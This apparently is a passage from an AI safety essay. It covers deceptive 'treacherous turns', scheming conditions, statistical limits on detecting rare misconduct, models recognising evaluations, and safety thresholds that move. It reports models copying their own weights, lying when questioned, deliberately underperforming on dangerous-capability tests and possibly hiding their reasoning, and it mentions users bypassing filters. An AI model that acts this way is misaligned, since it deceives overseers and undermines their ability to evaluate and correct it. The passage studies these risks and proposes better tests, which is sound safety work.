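The turn need not involve deception. In another of his examples, a system learns to please its makers by behaving helpfully, then becomes capable enough to please them more effectively by putting electrodes in their brains. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets stricter conditions for a deliberately deceptive turn. The system must understand its own situation, have goals that extend beyond the task its developer is training it on, and expect that behaving well now will help it gain power to pursue those goals later.

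The statistical problem resembles censoring, except that what is lacking is opportunity rather than time. Suppose a model completes a million runs without misconduct, but only one run in 100,000 gives it a realistic chance to succeed at something harmful. Then only ten runs show what it does with such a chance, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 percent on the probability of misconduct when it has one. Waiting does not improve this bound unless more such chances arise.

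Critics reply that weaker systems would reveal their harmful goals, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called a "sordid stumble". To hide such goals, a system must recognise when people are watching, keep its story consistent and judge correctly when it can win. If the goals appear before systems have all of these skills, some systems will act on them too early and fail. Suppose three generations have harmful goals before one can succeed, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of making a slip that people notice. The chance of no warning is then 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

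That estimate assumes that the generations fail independently, but successive models are trained in similar ways, and a developer that trains away each visible failure may leave the hidden ones in place. The warning must also come in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the breach of January 2026, and at one release every 75 days, nearly three newer models would have come out by then.

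Some evidence already supports the reply. Bova and colleagues describe tests by Apollo Research in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, often lied about it when questioned, and deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 also left records that investigators could read. These systems were capable of misconduct but did not reliably conceal it. Such cases make it less likely that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe, although they do not show how many attempts stayed hidden.

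Other evidence suggests that models can already tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it which were tests. It classed at least 98.9 percent of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. These results are not evidence of harmful goals, since a model might also have innocent reasons to treat an obviously artificial situation differently. But they weaken the warning argument, which depends partly on models being unable to tell tests from real use.

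Visible misconduct could fall because models behave better or because they conceal misconduct better, so a falling rate does not favour either side. It would be more useful to give models the same opportunity to misbehave in settings they recognise as tests and in settings they take to be real, and compare the rates. Rates that stayed equal as models became more capable would count against Bostrom's argument, while a growing excess of misconduct when models believed they were unobserved would support it.

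Simulated deployments could help create realistic settings. In Williams and colleagues' study, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model much to gain from misconduct, so evaluators would have to add convincing opportunities for it without making the setting look artificial. They would also need to understand why the model acted as it did. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

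### Thresholds that move

The safety threshold might change by the time a successor is released, even if the successor is identical to its predecessor. More attempts at misuse lower the threshold, as the expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues implies, and so do better tools for attackers. The risk from systems already released can therefore grow even when nobody releases a new one.

Safeguards move the threshold in the other direction, but a record that depends on them is valid only while they work. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful answers, and a million filtered uses produce no harm. The upper bound on the rate of harm is three per million uses. If users then learn to bypass the filter completely, the bound rises to 300 per million, even though the model is the same. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model, and the people most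 determined to cause harm are likely to adapt theirs.

Other AI systems can raise or lower the threshold in ways that older incident records don't reflect. If defenders use AI to repair software flaws quickly, a model that could have caused great damage a year ago may now find few targets. If attackers combine several models that each seemed safe alone, the threshold for each may fall.

The pace calculation can include this movement. Suppose the threshold lies on the same scale as capability and halves every m months. While the evidence about a model matures, the margin between the most capable models and the threshold shrinks by a factor of

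2^(L/d) × 2^(L/m)

If harm is delayed by one year, capability doubles every four months and the threshold halves every year, the margin shrinks by a factor of 8 × 2, or 16, over the delay. If defences instead doubled the threshold every year, the margin would still shrink by a factor of 8/2, or 4. Defences would have to double the threshold every four months to keep the margin constant.
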